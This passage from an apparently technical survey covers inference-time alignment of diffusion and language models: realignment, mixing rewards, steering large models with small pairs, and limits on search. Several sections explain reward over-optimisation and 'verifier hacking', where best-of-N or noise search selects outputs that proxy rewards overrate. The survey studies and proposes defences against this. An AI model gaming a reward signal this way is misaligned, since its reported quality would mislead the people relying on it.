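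The second term doesn't contain x, so it disappears when the mixture is rescaled. This leaves a bell curve with variance σ² and centre μ, the weighted average of the two centres. The program therefore runs both networks, averages their centres and adds the usual noise. DeRa has to rescale the probabilities of a whole vocabulary at each token, but here the rescaling needs no computation.

### How well DeRaDiff imitates retraining

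Manujith and colleagues used Diffusion-DPO, a version of DPO for diffusion models, to align SDXL at six values of β. They then used each model to imitate the others and compared average scores on 500 prompts. The main measure was PickScore, a network trained to predict which of two images people prefer. The table shows the results when the model trained at β = 2,000 imitates the others.

| Target β | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
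|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight w | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Trained at the target β | 0.2273 | 0.2314 | 0.2313 | 0.2311 | 0.2312 | 0.2308 |
| DeRaDiff | 0.2243 | 0.2296 | 0.2313 | 0.2312 | 0.2309 | 0.2305 |

The mean absolute error over the 15 pairs of models with w below 1 was 3.55 × 10⁻⁴, about 0.15% of a typical score. However, the scores span only 0.0006 from β = 1,000 to β = 10,000, less than twice that error.

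A simple baseline is to assume that the target model scores the same as the model being adjusted. Going by the rounded scores in the table, this baseline has an average error of about 0.0015 over the 15 pairs, four times that of DeRaDiff. Almost all of the difference comes from the five pairs that start from the β = 500 model, which had over-optimised its reward. Over the other ten pairs, the baseline's average error is only 0.0003. The test therefore gives good evidence that DeRaDiff can weaken the alignment of an over-aligned model, but little evidence that it can distinguish between alignment strengths that don't cause over-optimisation.

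A second experiment supports the first of these conclusions. Manujith and colleagues took three over-optimised models, used DeRaDiff to weaken their alignment to β = 2,000, and measured FID against images from a model trained at that β. FID fell from 73.0 to 50.7 for the worst model (β = 250), from 61.6 to 47.1 for β = 500, and from 50.0 to 48.4 for β = 750. Some of the remaining FID may come from ordinary variation between sets of 1,000 images.

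Weights above 1 worked much less well. Over the 15 pairs in that direction, with weights of up to 20, the mean PickScore error was 0.0049, almost 14 times as large. Realigned models usually scored too low, and their images developed artefacts like those of over-optimised models. Manujith and colleagues point out that the combined variance may stop being positive when w exceeds 1, but that can only happen if the two models have different variances. If they share a noise schedule, the combined variance is σ² for any w, so the errors presumably come from mixing the models step by step and from extrapolating beyond what the aligned model learned.

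Like DeRa, the method runs two networks at every step. Its developers recommend it mainly for finding a promising range of β before retraining. Each alignment run on SDXL took them about 336 GPU-hours.

### Mixing several rewards

The same averaging works for several rewards. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 for ImageReward, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, and another for VILA, which rates an image's beauty. They then averaged the drifts of the two copies in the proportion the user chose. The table shows results for equal weights on 1,000 test prompts.

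| Method | Prompt match (ImageReward) | Beauty (VILA) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.22 | −0.14 | 5.5 |
| Averaged parameters | −0.12 | −0.04 | 5.5 |
| CoDe | 0.30 | −0.04 | 185.3 |
| Reward gradients | −0.08 | 0.14 | 121.6 |
| Averaged drifts | 0.27 | 0.21 | 11.1 |
| One drift chosen at random per step | 0.31 | 0.14 | 5.6 |
| Retrained for this mix | 0.34 | 0.14 | 5.5 |

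Averaging drifts did about as well as retraining and far better than averaging the two models' parameters. CoDe with 20 candidates matched prompts well but took 17 times as long. These times don't include fine-tuning, which only the methods that use aligned models need.

The row before last uses a shortcut with no good equivalent in text. At each step, the program runs only one of the two aligned models, picked at random with probability equal to its weight. Because an image is the sum of many small steps, the random choices average out, and Cheng and colleagues prove that in the limit of infinitely small steps the distribution of images is the same as if both models ran at every step. With text, drawing each token from a randomly chosen model would give an arithmetic average of the two models' probabilities, but the theory requires a geometric average. The shortcut doesn't work for realignment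 with w above 1, since the base model would have to be picked with a negative probability.

In *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (April 2026), Zhang, Wang and Zou argue that Diffusion Blend and DeRaDiff both introduce errors that are hard to quantify, and they propose an objective for which mixing is exact. It applies controlled decoding's token-level objective to denoising steps, so the value of each step is the expected reward if the base model finished the image. They take the solution from a 2024 paper by Zeng and colleagues on token-level DPO, so this theory also came from work on language models.

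Mixing is exact here because expected rewards add up. If a user wants half of one reward and half of another, the expected value of the mix is half of each expected value. The best step for the mix is then the product of the aligned models' steps, each raised to the power of its weight. For two models with weights w₁ and w₂ that sum to 1, the result is a bell curve with

1/σ² = w₁/σ₁² + w₂/σ₂² and μ = σ² · (w₁ · μ₁/σ₁² + w₂ · μ₂/σ₂²)

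Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the sampler is the same as DeRaDiff's. It reduces to Diffusion Blend if the variances are equal. If they differ, the model with the smaller variance has more influence. For example, with equal weights and variances of 1 and 0.64, the second model contributes 61% of the centre.

The guarantee of no approximation error does not extend to the usual objective for whole images, where the mixture is still only approximate because soft values do not add up as expected rewards do. It also does not cover the models in the paper's experiments. The theorem requires models that are optimal for the new objective, but Zhang and colleagues trained theirs with DPOK, a reinforcement learning method in which the model being trained finishes each image.

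With equal weights, the mixture still did better than averaged parameters, scoring 0.61 against 0.38 for prompt match and 0.26 against 0.04 for beauty. The test had only 25 prompts, with 32 images for each.

### Steering a large model with a small pair

In September 2026, Xie and colleagues introduced AlignGraft, which takes the change that alignment made in one model and applies it to another. At each step, three frozen models read the same noisy image:

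1. The large model computes its velocity.
2. The small aligned model and its base compute theirs, and the program subtracts the second from the first.
3. The program multiplies this difference by a strength w, adds it to the large model's velocity and takes an ordinary sampling step.

The rule follows from implicit rewards. The small pair's log-ratio gives the reward divided by β, so the target is the large model's distribution multiplied by the w-th power of that ratio:

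target ∝ large · (small aligned / small base)ʷ

Taking the logarithm and then the gradient turns this into a sum of scores:

target score = large score + w · (small aligned score − small base score)

This equation is for clean images. Xie and colleagues apply it to noisy images at every noise level t. For a flow model, score and velocity are related by

score = −(xₜ + (1 − t) · velocity) / t

When this is substituted for each score, the xₜ terms of the small pair cancel, and the factor (1 − t)/t appears on every velocity and cancels too:

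target velocity = large velocity + w · (small aligned velocity − small base velocity)

Proxy-tuning does the same with the logits of language models, and the two formulas correspond term by term.

| Part of the rule | Proxy-tuning | AlignGraft |
|---|---|---|
| Large frozen model | Logits for the next token | Velocity of the noisy image |
| Small pair | Tuned logits − untuned logits | Aligned velocity − base velocity |
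| Strength | 1 | 1 to 3 in the main tests |
| After adding | Rescale over the vocabulary and draw a token | Take an ordinary sampling step |
| What the models must share | Vocabulary | Latent space, text encoders and noising process |

Adding logits multiplies the models' next-token probabilities, and adding velocities multiplies their densities at a single noise level. In both cases, if the large model is the same as the small base model and the strength is 1, the formula returns the small aligned model.

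Xie and colleagues credit the velocity difference to earlier work, namely reinforcement learning guidance, proxy-tuning, and Delta Sampling, a December 2025 method that moves styles and small add-on modules between diffusion models. They say their contribution is using it to transfer a reward across model sizes. They also write that text methods have to search or rerank because their states are discrete. That is true of weak-to-strong search, but proxy-tuning neither searches nor reranks.

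The diffusion models must share a latent space, just as language models must share a vocabulary. Most current image generators denoise a compressed version of the image, the latent, which a separate network decodes into pixels. Adding two velocities makes sense only if each number in the latent represents the same thing in both models, so a Stable Diffusion pair cannot steer FLUX. Xie and colleagues leave transfer between different latent spaces to future work.

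### Results for images and video

In the main experiments, a pair based on the 2.5-billion-parameter Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium steered the 8-billion-parameter Large version. In the FLUX test, the pair and the steered model were the same size. In the video test, a Wan pair with 1.3 billion parameters steered a 14-billion-parameter model. HPS and MPS are networks that predict human preferences, and GenEval checks whether an image contains the right objects, colours and positions.

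| Transfer | Measure | Pair's base | Pair's aligned model | Frozen model | Frozen model, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, w = 3 | HPS | 0.300 | 0.332 | 0.307 | 0.336 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, w = 2 | GenEval | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| FLUX.1-dev to FLUX.1-Krea, w = 1 | HPS | 0.309 | 0.346 | 0.305 | 0.331 |
| Wan video, w = 1 | HPS | 0.224 | 0.278 | 0.229 | 0.284 |
| Wan video, w = 1 | MPS | 0.088 → 0.087 | 0.101 | 0.097 | 0.112 |

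The last row gives two scores for the pair's base model because Xie and colleagues ran it with two sets of random seeds. The second score is the one to compare with the rest of the row.

Steering improved the large frozen model in every case. On GenEval, the largest gain was in placing objects correctly relative to each other, which rose from 0.28 to 0.91. Counting rose from 0.67 to 0.84. But the small aligned model still scored higher overall, 0.93 against 0.90 for the steered model, so the small model is the better choice if only GenEval matters. The reason to steer the large model is its better image quality, though the evidence for that is mostly sample images.

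In the FLUX test, steering raised the model's HPS by 70% as much as alignment had raised the HPS of the pair's base model. FLUX.1-Krea and FLUX.1-dev are related but separately trained, so the signal isn't limited to the model that produced it. In the video test, steering raised HPS by as much as alignment had for the pair's base model, and an automatic score for motion quality stayed about the same.

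The Wan pairs were trained by following the gradient of the reward and stopping early, without a KL penalty. The log-ratio of such a pair is not a calibrated reward, as Xie and colleagues point out, and the derivation strictly doesn't apply. The method's success here suggests that the velocity difference is a useful direction even when the theory behind it doesn't hold.

All the measurements come from automatic scorers. The pair in the first row was trained with PickScore as the reward, so exploiting that reward does not fully explain the rise in HPS, although the two scorers, both trained on human choices, may share some biases. The GenEval pair was trained with the same scorer that produced its results. The video tests used only 100 prompts, and chance noticeably affected the scores. Two sets of clips from the unsteered 14-billion-parameter model, made with different random seeds, had HPS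 scores of 0.229 and 0.238, a difference of about 15% of the gain from steering.

As w increased, most scores rose to a peak and then fell. The best w for preferences and GenEval was usually between 2 and 4. At high values, the PickScore pair produced gaudy, oversaturated colours, and the GenEval pair put objects on a plain white background.

The extra computation, which Xie and colleagues describe as small, depends on the sizes of the models. If computation grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the pair adds about 19% for Wan, 63% for Stable Diffusion, and 200% for FLUX, where all three models are the same size.

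### How exact the transfer is

Xie and colleagues call the transfer exact and prove two statements. First, multiplying the large model's distribution at one noise level by the pair's ratio at that level, raised to the power w, changes the velocity by exactly w times the difference between the pair's velocities. Second, a single noisy sampling step with the new velocity exactly reproduces the product of the models' steps. Neither guarantees that the finished images follow the target distribution, because tilting the clean distribution and then adding noise can give a different result from adding noise and then tilting.

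Suppose a base model generates one-pixel images whose values follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and alignment with a reward for values near 0 has reduced the standard deviation to 0.5. Realignment with w = 0.5 should give the geometric mixture of the base and aligned distributions. Multiplying bell curves adds their values of 1/variance, each weighted here by 0.5, so the target has 1/variance = 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 4 = 2.5, or a standard deviation of 0.63.

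A deterministic flow sampler starts from noise with a standard deviation of 1. Over the whole run, the base model's velocity multiplies the pixel by 1 and the aligned model's multiplies it by 0.5. Mixing the velocities equally multiplies the pixel by the geometric mean of these factors, √(1 · 0.5), so the final standard deviation is about 0.71. The table shows this case and three others, all with the same small pair of models.

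| Standard deviation of the steered model | w | Target | Result of adding velocities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as the small base) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 (same as the small base) | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 1 (same as the small base) | 2 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

The rule is exact in the first row, where it reproduces the small aligned model. It is also exact if all the models produce bell curves of the same width and alignment only moves the centre. With w = 2 it overshoots, and in the last row it falls well short even though w is 1.

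A formula in the paper's appendix shows the general reason. At any noise level, the pair's ratio equals the average of exp(reward/β) over the clean images that the small base might produce from the noisy one, divided by Z. The pair therefore supplies the small base's soft value function. An exact sampler for the large model needs the average of exp(w · reward/β) over the clean images that the *large* model might produce. AlignGraft applies the power w after averaging instead of before, as classifier guidance does with a scale other than 1, and it averages over the small base's images instead of the large model's. The second error also occurs with a small pair of language models.

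Xie and colleagues concede both approximations. They describe tilting each noise level separately as a standard construction with the same status as classifier-free guidance, and say that the small pair's value function is a valid substitute only where the models' distributions overlap. But they argue that w should be the same at every noise level, because a varying weight would be inconsistent with the tilt being a ratio of densities. The one-pixel example contradicts this, because reaching the target for w = 0.5 exactly would require a weight on the velocity difference that starts at 0.8 near pure noise, falls to 0.71 halfway and ends at 0.5.

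### Correcting the mixture with particles

Weighted particles can remove this kind of error. The derivation of DeRaDiff's step discarded a term, w(1 − w) · (μ₁ − μ₂)², because it didn't depend on the next state. But it does depend on the current one, so discarding it treats all noisy images alike when the exact mixture would prefer some to others. To restore it, a program can run several images side by side and multiply each one's weight at every step by

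exp(−w(1 − w) · (μ₁ − μ₂)² / 2σ²)

If the two centres are one standard deviation σ apart, this factor is 0.88 for w = 0.5 and 2.72 for w = 2. The exact mixture therefore favours images on which the models agree when w is below 1, and images on which they disagree when w is above 1. If the steps are small and both models are accurate, resampling the images in proportion to their weights approaches the right distribution as the number of particles grows.

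Feynman–Kac correctors apply this idea in continuous time. They use the same mathematics as Feynman–Kac steering, but correct for the way models are combined as well as for a reward. The first versions covered only a few combinations, such as products and geometric averages. *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (Mattar and Freedman, October 2026) derived the weights for nearly any function of several models' densities, with an optional tilt towards a reward. AlignGraft's target is one such function, combining the densities of three models.

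The method starts from a distribution that is easy to sample, such as pure noise, and gradually changes it into the target. Each particle moves with the velocity of one of the models, and its weight records how far this movement departs from the intended path. To compute the weight, the program must also track the density each model assigns to each particle.

Mattar and Freedman first tested the correctors on two overlapping bell curves in two dimensions, where they knew the correct distribution. The target favoured points likely under one model and unlikely under the other. With 100,000 particles per model, the samples closely matched the target. They then trained one small model on handwritten 1s and 6s and another on 1s and 7s. The same kind of target favours 6s, which only the first model was trained on, or 7s if the models swap roles. The correct distribution is unknown here, so they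 judged the results by looking at the generated digits and their weights.

Mattar and Freedman take several numerical precautions even with these 28 × 28 pixel images. Tracking the densities exactly would take 784 backward passes per model at every step, so they estimate the required quantity from 10 random directions. They also cap the densities to prevent overflow. Using the correctors with AlignGraft would require these estimates for three large networks and many particles, while AlignGraft alone makes a single image without any backward passes.

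## Reward errors and computing cost as limits on search, 2022 to 2026

Generating more candidates takes more computation and gives a search more chances to find outputs that the reward model scores too highly. This over-optimisation also occurs with guidance, as AlignGraft's scores peaked and then fell as its guidance strength increased.

### Where true reward peaks

Measuring over-optimisation with human judges would take an enormous number of judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a reward model stand in for the judges:

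1. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, defined which answers were truly better.
2. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one with the higher gold score.
3. Smaller reward models, the proxies, learned from these comparisons. They had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. Best-of-N used a proxy to select answers from a 1.2-billion-parameter language model, and the gold model scored the winners.

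The proxy's score kept rising with N, but the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, the gold scores closely followed

gold score = d · (a − b · d)

where a and b depend on the proxy, and the base model's average score is zero. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to N = 60,000.

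The gold score peaks where the slope is zero, at d = a/(2b), and its value there is a²/(4b). The table shows the curve for the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.25, using the usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-N.

| N | 1 | 16 | 148 | 4,736 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL from base | 0 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 7.5 | 10.0 |
| Gold score | 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 |

In this example, sampling 16 answers gives 90% of the maximum gain. The gain declines slowly after the peak because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of N.

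Larger proxies reached higher peak gold scores, and a and b changed smoothly with proxy size. Training on more comparisons also generally helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than guessing. Using a larger base model hardly changed the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked.

Results for individual prompts are much noisier than the averages. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. At N = 30,000 it was an answer about potholes, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold model's scores are therefore a questionable measure of how good an answer to a riddle is, and the experiment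 measures only how far the proxy scores depart from them.

Random errors alone would not explain the decline. Suppose a proxy's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and the noise follow bell curves with the same variance. Selecting answers that score 2 points above average then raises the true reward by 1 point on average. The true reward rises half as much as the score, but it does not fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better, and selection then finds answers so long that this is no longer true.

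Reinforcement learning also over-optimised, following a slightly different curve and using much more KL divergence than best-of-N. Adding a KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the base model. It had the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Fine-tuning without a separate reward model can also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. It is less clear how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied that amount without finding an explicit law.

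### Rare answers with large errors

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derived how much harm an imperfect reward model can do. Their results depend on two quantities. The first is ε, the reward model's typical error (root mean square) on answers drawn from the base model. The second is coverage, which describes how readily the base model produces good answers. For a good distribution π* that the search tries to match, the coverage coefficient is

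C = average of π*(y)/p(y) over answers y drawn from π*

For example, suppose 5% of the base model's answers are correct, and π* is the base model restricted to those. Each correct answer is then 20 times as likely under π* as under the base model, so C = 20. A larger C means worse coverage.

They prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall from π* of less than about √C · ε, however much it computes. For best-of-N, leaving out constants, logarithms and the range of the rewards, the guarantee is

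shortfall ≤ C/N + √N · ε

The first term falls as N grows because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. The second term rises because the reward model can be badly wrong about rare answers and still have a small average error. With ε = 0.05, the mean squared error is 0.0025. An answer that the base model gives once in 100 draws can be overrated by 0.5, since 0.5²/100 = 0.0025, and one that it gives once in 400 draws can be overrated by 1. Best-of-N with N = 400 has a 63% chance of drawing the second answer, and will probably return it if it does.

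Even with the N that best balances the two terms, the shortfall shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N cannot do better in general. If the reward model's errors became 100 times smaller, the best possible guarantee would improve 100-fold, but the guarantee for best-of-N would improve only about 22-fold. Best-of-N does match the best possible rate under a stricter coverage condition, which limits the largest ratio π*(y)/p(y) instead of the average.

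Their remedy, which they call inference-time pessimism, replaces the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence. This penalty grows with the square of the ratio between the new and old probabilities, so making a rare answer common is very expensive. The resulting distribution is

q(y) = p(y) · max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β)

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multiplier grows in proportion to the reward, while that of the tilted distribution grows exponentially. To sample from q, the program does the following:

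1. It draws N answers and finds the λ for which the average multiplier is 1.
2. It goes through N further answers in random order and accepts each with a probability proportional to its multiplier.
3. It returns the first answer it accepts, or one extra draw if it accepts none.

Raising N only makes the program sample from q more accurately. It doesn't make the search greedier, because β controls how heavily the program weights the reward model's scores.

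In the three-answer example, answers A, B and C have base probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. A modified version adds a worthless answer D, which the base model gives once in 10,000 draws and the reward model wrongly scores at 10.

| Method | Probability of returning D |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.01% |
| Best-of-100 | 1% |
| Best-of-10,000 | 63% |
| Tilted distribution, β = 1 | 51% |
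| Pessimistic distribution, β = 1 | 0.1% |

The tilted distribution does almost as badly as best-of-10,000, so sampling from it exactly does not protect against errors this large. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the distribution can fall short of the best possible guarantee whatever the value of β.

They tested the method on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH), and the mathematics and chemistry questions of MMLU, a general knowledge test. The table gives the percentage improvement in accuracy over a single answer from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. Each pair of numbers shows best-of-N (with N = 8,192) first and the pessimistic method second.

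| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 / 0.9 | −5.6 / −0.7 | 3.3 / 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | 4.1 / 5.6 | 7.6 / 14.3 | 15.4 / 18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | 12.1 / 12.0 | 25.4 / 24.5 | 41.7 / 41.5 |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | 13.1 / 12.4 | 16.2 / 21.1 | 21.7 / 26.7 |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-N gave worse GSM8K answers than a single draw, and pessimism prevented this. Elsewhere the differences are mostly small, and Huang and colleagues say many are not statistically significant. The comparison also favours their method, because they used its best β in each case but didn't tune N for best-of-N. They suspect that right-or-wrong questions are an easy case for best-of-N. If π* is the base model restricted to correct answers, the average and largest ratios are equal, so the stricter kind of coverage adds no further requirement.

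### Sampling instead of maximising

QAlign, which Faria and Smith (2025) introduced in *Sample, Don't Search*, keeps the tilted distribution as its target and stops the search from going past it. It uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard way of sampling from a distribution by making a long series of random changes:

1. The base model writes a complete answer.
2. The program picks a random position in the answer, keeps the text before it and has the base model rewrite the rest.
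3. It accepts the new version with probability min(1, exp((new reward − old reward)/β) · old length/new length), and otherwise keeps the old one.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, recording the current answer each time.

If a rewrite of the same length lowers the reward by 0.5 and β is 0.5, the program accepts it 37% of the time. The base model's probabilities cancel out of the acceptance rule, because the rule divides the rewrite's weight in the tilted distribution by its chance of being proposed, and both are proportional to its base probability. The method therefore works with a model that returns only text. The length ratio corrects for the random position, since any given position is less likely to be chosen in a longer answer.

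The chain produces many answers, and QAlign returns the most typical one. For questions with a definite answer, this is the most common final answer. For open-ended tasks, it is the text that shares the most words with the others, as measured by ROUGE.

Faria and Smith also explain that drawing more samples weakens the regularisation in best-of-N, whereas QAlign approaches the same target however long it runs. For example, if the rewards of the base model's answers are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, best-of-N reaches about the same typical reward as the tilted distribution with β = 0.45 at N = 64, and with β = 0.32 at N = 1,024.

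The main test used Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, as it was before preference training. The reward model came from the same project. The table shows accuracy with 1,024 samples per question. Majority voting returns the most common answer without using the reward model, and weighted voting weights each answer in proportion to exp(reward/β).

| Test | Best-of-N | Majority voting | Weighted voting | QAlign | DPO model, majority voting |
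|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 31.6 | 49.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 | 55.8 |
| GSM8K | 74.3 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.3 | 43.7 | 46.1 | 51.5 | 45.4 |
| MMLU | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| Following instructions | 59.3 | 72.6 | 49.5 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| Average | 53.5 | 62.3 | 59.2 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

Majority voting, which ignores the reward model, scored nearly nine points higher on average than best-of-N. Voting therefore accounts for much of QAlign's advantage over best-of-N. The fairest measure of what the reward model added is QAlign's further gain of about five points over majority voting alone.

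With a reward model trained for mathematics, best-of-N temporarily outperformed QAlign on GSM8K, but then best-of-N's error rate began to rise. On a version of GSM8K with changed numbers and extra clauses, where the reward model was less reliable, QAlign only matched majority voting.

QAlign's protection against reward errors depends on β. Faria and Smith set β so that the chain accepted about half its proposals on 128 training questions, which keeps the chain moving but doesn't measure how reliable the reward model is. The chain can also be slow to reach answers that take a different approach, because a rewrite from a random position rarely changes the first few words. It generates about half as many tokens as the same number of independent answers would need, but it has to generate its answers one after another, so extra processors can't speed up a single chain.

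### Verifier hacking in images

Ma and colleagues found the same problem, verifier hacking, when they searched for better starting noise. On ImageNet, a classifier scores one image at a time, so it does not reward variety. As the search grew, the selected images of each class became more and more alike.

With text prompts, the images changed in different ways depending on the verifier. The table shows results for FLUX.1-dev images selected by random search with each verifier. Google's Gemini gave the overall grades.

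| Verifier used for selection | Aesthetic score | CLIP score | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 84.3 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.38 | 0.69 | 86.0 |
| CLIP | 5.68 | 0.82 | 86.2 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 87.1 |
| All three, by average rank | 6.06 | 0.77 | 88.2 |

Selecting images for either beauty or prompt match slightly reduced the other. Combining the verifiers' rankings avoided both losses, since an image that exploits one verifier usually ranks lower with another. Eisenstein and colleagues had already reported in 2023 that a similar remedy, combining several reward models, reduces reward hacking in language models but doesn't eliminate it.

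The damage in these tests was mild, and even the narrow verifiers raised the overall grade. Ma and colleagues explain that search chooses only among images that the unchanged model can produce. They contrast this with fine-tuning experiments by Clark and colleagues, in which training hard on an aesthetic or CLIP reward could make a model produce a single kind of high-scoring image.

### Keeping optimised noise ordinary

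Search loses that protection if it can alter the noise freely. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, adjust the noise by gradient ascent on the reward of the finished image. They adjust both the starting noise and the noise the sampler adds at each denoising step, which gives finer control and speeds up the optimisation. When they optimised for brightness with the prompt "black duck", the duck had turned white after 50 gradient steps.

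They trace this to noise that the diffusion model never saw in training. The starting noise for a standard Stable Diffusion 1.5 image consists of 16,384 random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The square root of the sum of their squares is almost always between about 126 and 130. An all-zero vector has the highest probability density, but a sampler will practically never draw anything close to it. A simple penalty on low density would therefore push the noise toward the all-zero vector, which is unlike the noise the model saw in training.

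Tang and colleagues instead penalise noise with unlikely statistics. They split the noise into pairs of numbers and check whether the pairs average about zero and have roughly the expected variances and correlations. They repeat the checks on random rearrangements of the noise, because genuine noise stays just as typical when shuffled. Inequalities from statistics give an upper limit on the probability of deviations as large as those observed, and the method adds a multiple of the logarithm of that limit to the reward.

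With the penalty, optimisation for brightness was somewhat slower, but the animals matched their prompts much better. The penalty had a smaller effect with rewards trained on human preferences, which conflict less with the prompts. When the target was an aesthetic score, the penalty kept two other preference scores from falling without noticeably slowing the optimisation. The penalty guards only against images outside the model's normal range. It would not prevent ordinary-looking images that exploit a flaw in the reward, which Tang and colleagues treat as a separate case.

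### Tempering early choices

Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization*, introduced DAS, the sequential Monte Carlo method that served as a baseline for Diffusion Tree Sampling. They argue that fine-tuning often over-optimises the reward, while approximate guidance fails to raise it enough. DAS aims to sample from the tilted distribution and uses tempering, which applies the reward weakly at first and raises its influence to full strength during sampling.

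The earlier four-particle example of Feynman–Kac steering shows why this helps. With the reward at full strength, resampling makes 2.8 copies of the best particle on average, and the two lowest-scoring particles usually disappear. At a tenth of that strength, the expected numbers of copies are 1.2, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.8, so every particle has a good chance of surviving. This matters most near the start of sampling, when reward estimates from the predicted clean sample are least reliable. The target distribution stays the same because the reward reaches full strength by the end.

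The remedies for text and image generation mostly have separate origins. The pessimistic method adapts a technique for fine-tuning language models whose cautious treatment of uncertain rewards came from reinforcement learning. QAlign is based on QUEST, a sampler for machine translation. Tang and colleagues designed their penalty for diffusion noise, and it has no direct counterpart in models that sample tokens. DAS builds on sequential Monte Carlo and tempering, which statisticians used long before researchers applied them to language or diffusion models.

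### Making search cheaper

Best-of-N uses most of its computation on answers it discards. Speculative rejection, a 2024 method, starts more answers than the processor's memory could hold at full length. Each time memory runs short, it scores the unfinished answers with the reward model and stops generating those with the lowest scores.

For example, writing 64 answers of 400 tokens takes 25,600 tokens. If the program drops half the remaining answers after 50, 100 and 200 tokens, it writes only 8,000. The developers report that the method is 16 to 32 times as efficient as best-of-N. It relies on an ordinary reward model to score unfinished answers, and Rashid and colleagues showed that such scores can be arbitrary in principle. But a bad score does less harm than in ARGS because several answers survive each cut.

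Greater efficiency is useful only up to the peak in true reward. In the illustrative curve above, best-of-148 already reaches that peak. With the same computation, a method 32 times as efficient could match best-of-4,736, but the true reward would fall from 1.00 to 0.87.

Guided speculative inference, from 2025, saves time by having a small model write candidates for a large one. The small model's candidates don't follow the large model's distribution, so the score has to correct for the difference:

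large · exp(r/β) = small · exp((r + β · log(large/small))/β)

Here "large" and "small" are the probabilities that the two models give a candidate. The program adds the correction in the inner bracket to each candidate's reward to get its score, then picks a candidate with probability proportional to exp(score/β). If the chosen candidate's score is too low, the large model generates that part of the answer instead. The developers report cutting latency by up to 28%. The reduction is modest partly because the large model must still process every candidate to compute its probability.

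### Training for search and learning from it

Developers usually train a model as though each user will receive a single random answer. A model whose answers always earn a reward of 1 has the same expected reward as a model whose answers earn 0 or 2 with equal chance. With best-of-4, the first still scores 1, but the second averages 1.875. Ordinary training does not favor the second model, and reinforcement learning often removes the variety that makes selection useful, as WebGPT's developers suspected in 2021.

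InfAlign, a method from December 2024, trains a language model for the search that will be used at inference. It replaces each answer's reward with the answer's percentile among the base model's answers, then transforms the percentile to suit the search method. For best-of-N, the transformation rises steeply near the highest percentiles, so training focuses on producing occasional excellent answers. Huang and colleagues note that such training targets a search method that their theory shows to be suboptimal, and they suggest designing training and search together.

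*Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) uses search to improve the model itself. Its method, DAV, alternates between searching at generation time for varied images with high rewards and training the diffusion model on those images. Each new search starts from the improved model. The reward need not be differentiable, so DAV also works for discrete diffusion models. After training, the user can generate images without extensive search. Researchers had already done something similar with language models, training them to imitate their own best-of-N answers.

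HyperAlign, from early 2026, trains a second network to adjust the diffusion model during generation. This network takes the prompt and the current noisy image as input and produces a small set of temporary changes to the model's weights. The original weights stay the same, but the second network must be trained for its reward, so HyperAlign's computing needs are closer to those of fine-tuning than to those of search.

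### Search and fine-tuning at equal total compute

A fair comparison has to include both the cost of preparation and the cost of each output. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) makes this distinction for methods that train a value function. Generating the training data and fitting the function are one-time costs, while steering adds to the cost of every sample. Fine-tuning becomes cheaper than search once

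number of outputs > one-time cost / extra cost of search per output

provided both reach the same quality. Tang and colleagues give enough data for a rough calculation, with all times measured on a single A800 processor. AlignProp and DDPO are fine-tuning methods. The table assumes that a fine-tuned model generates as quickly as the original.

| Method | Preparation | Time per image | Aesthetic score | HPS |
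|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | – | 2 seconds | 5.37 | 0.278 |
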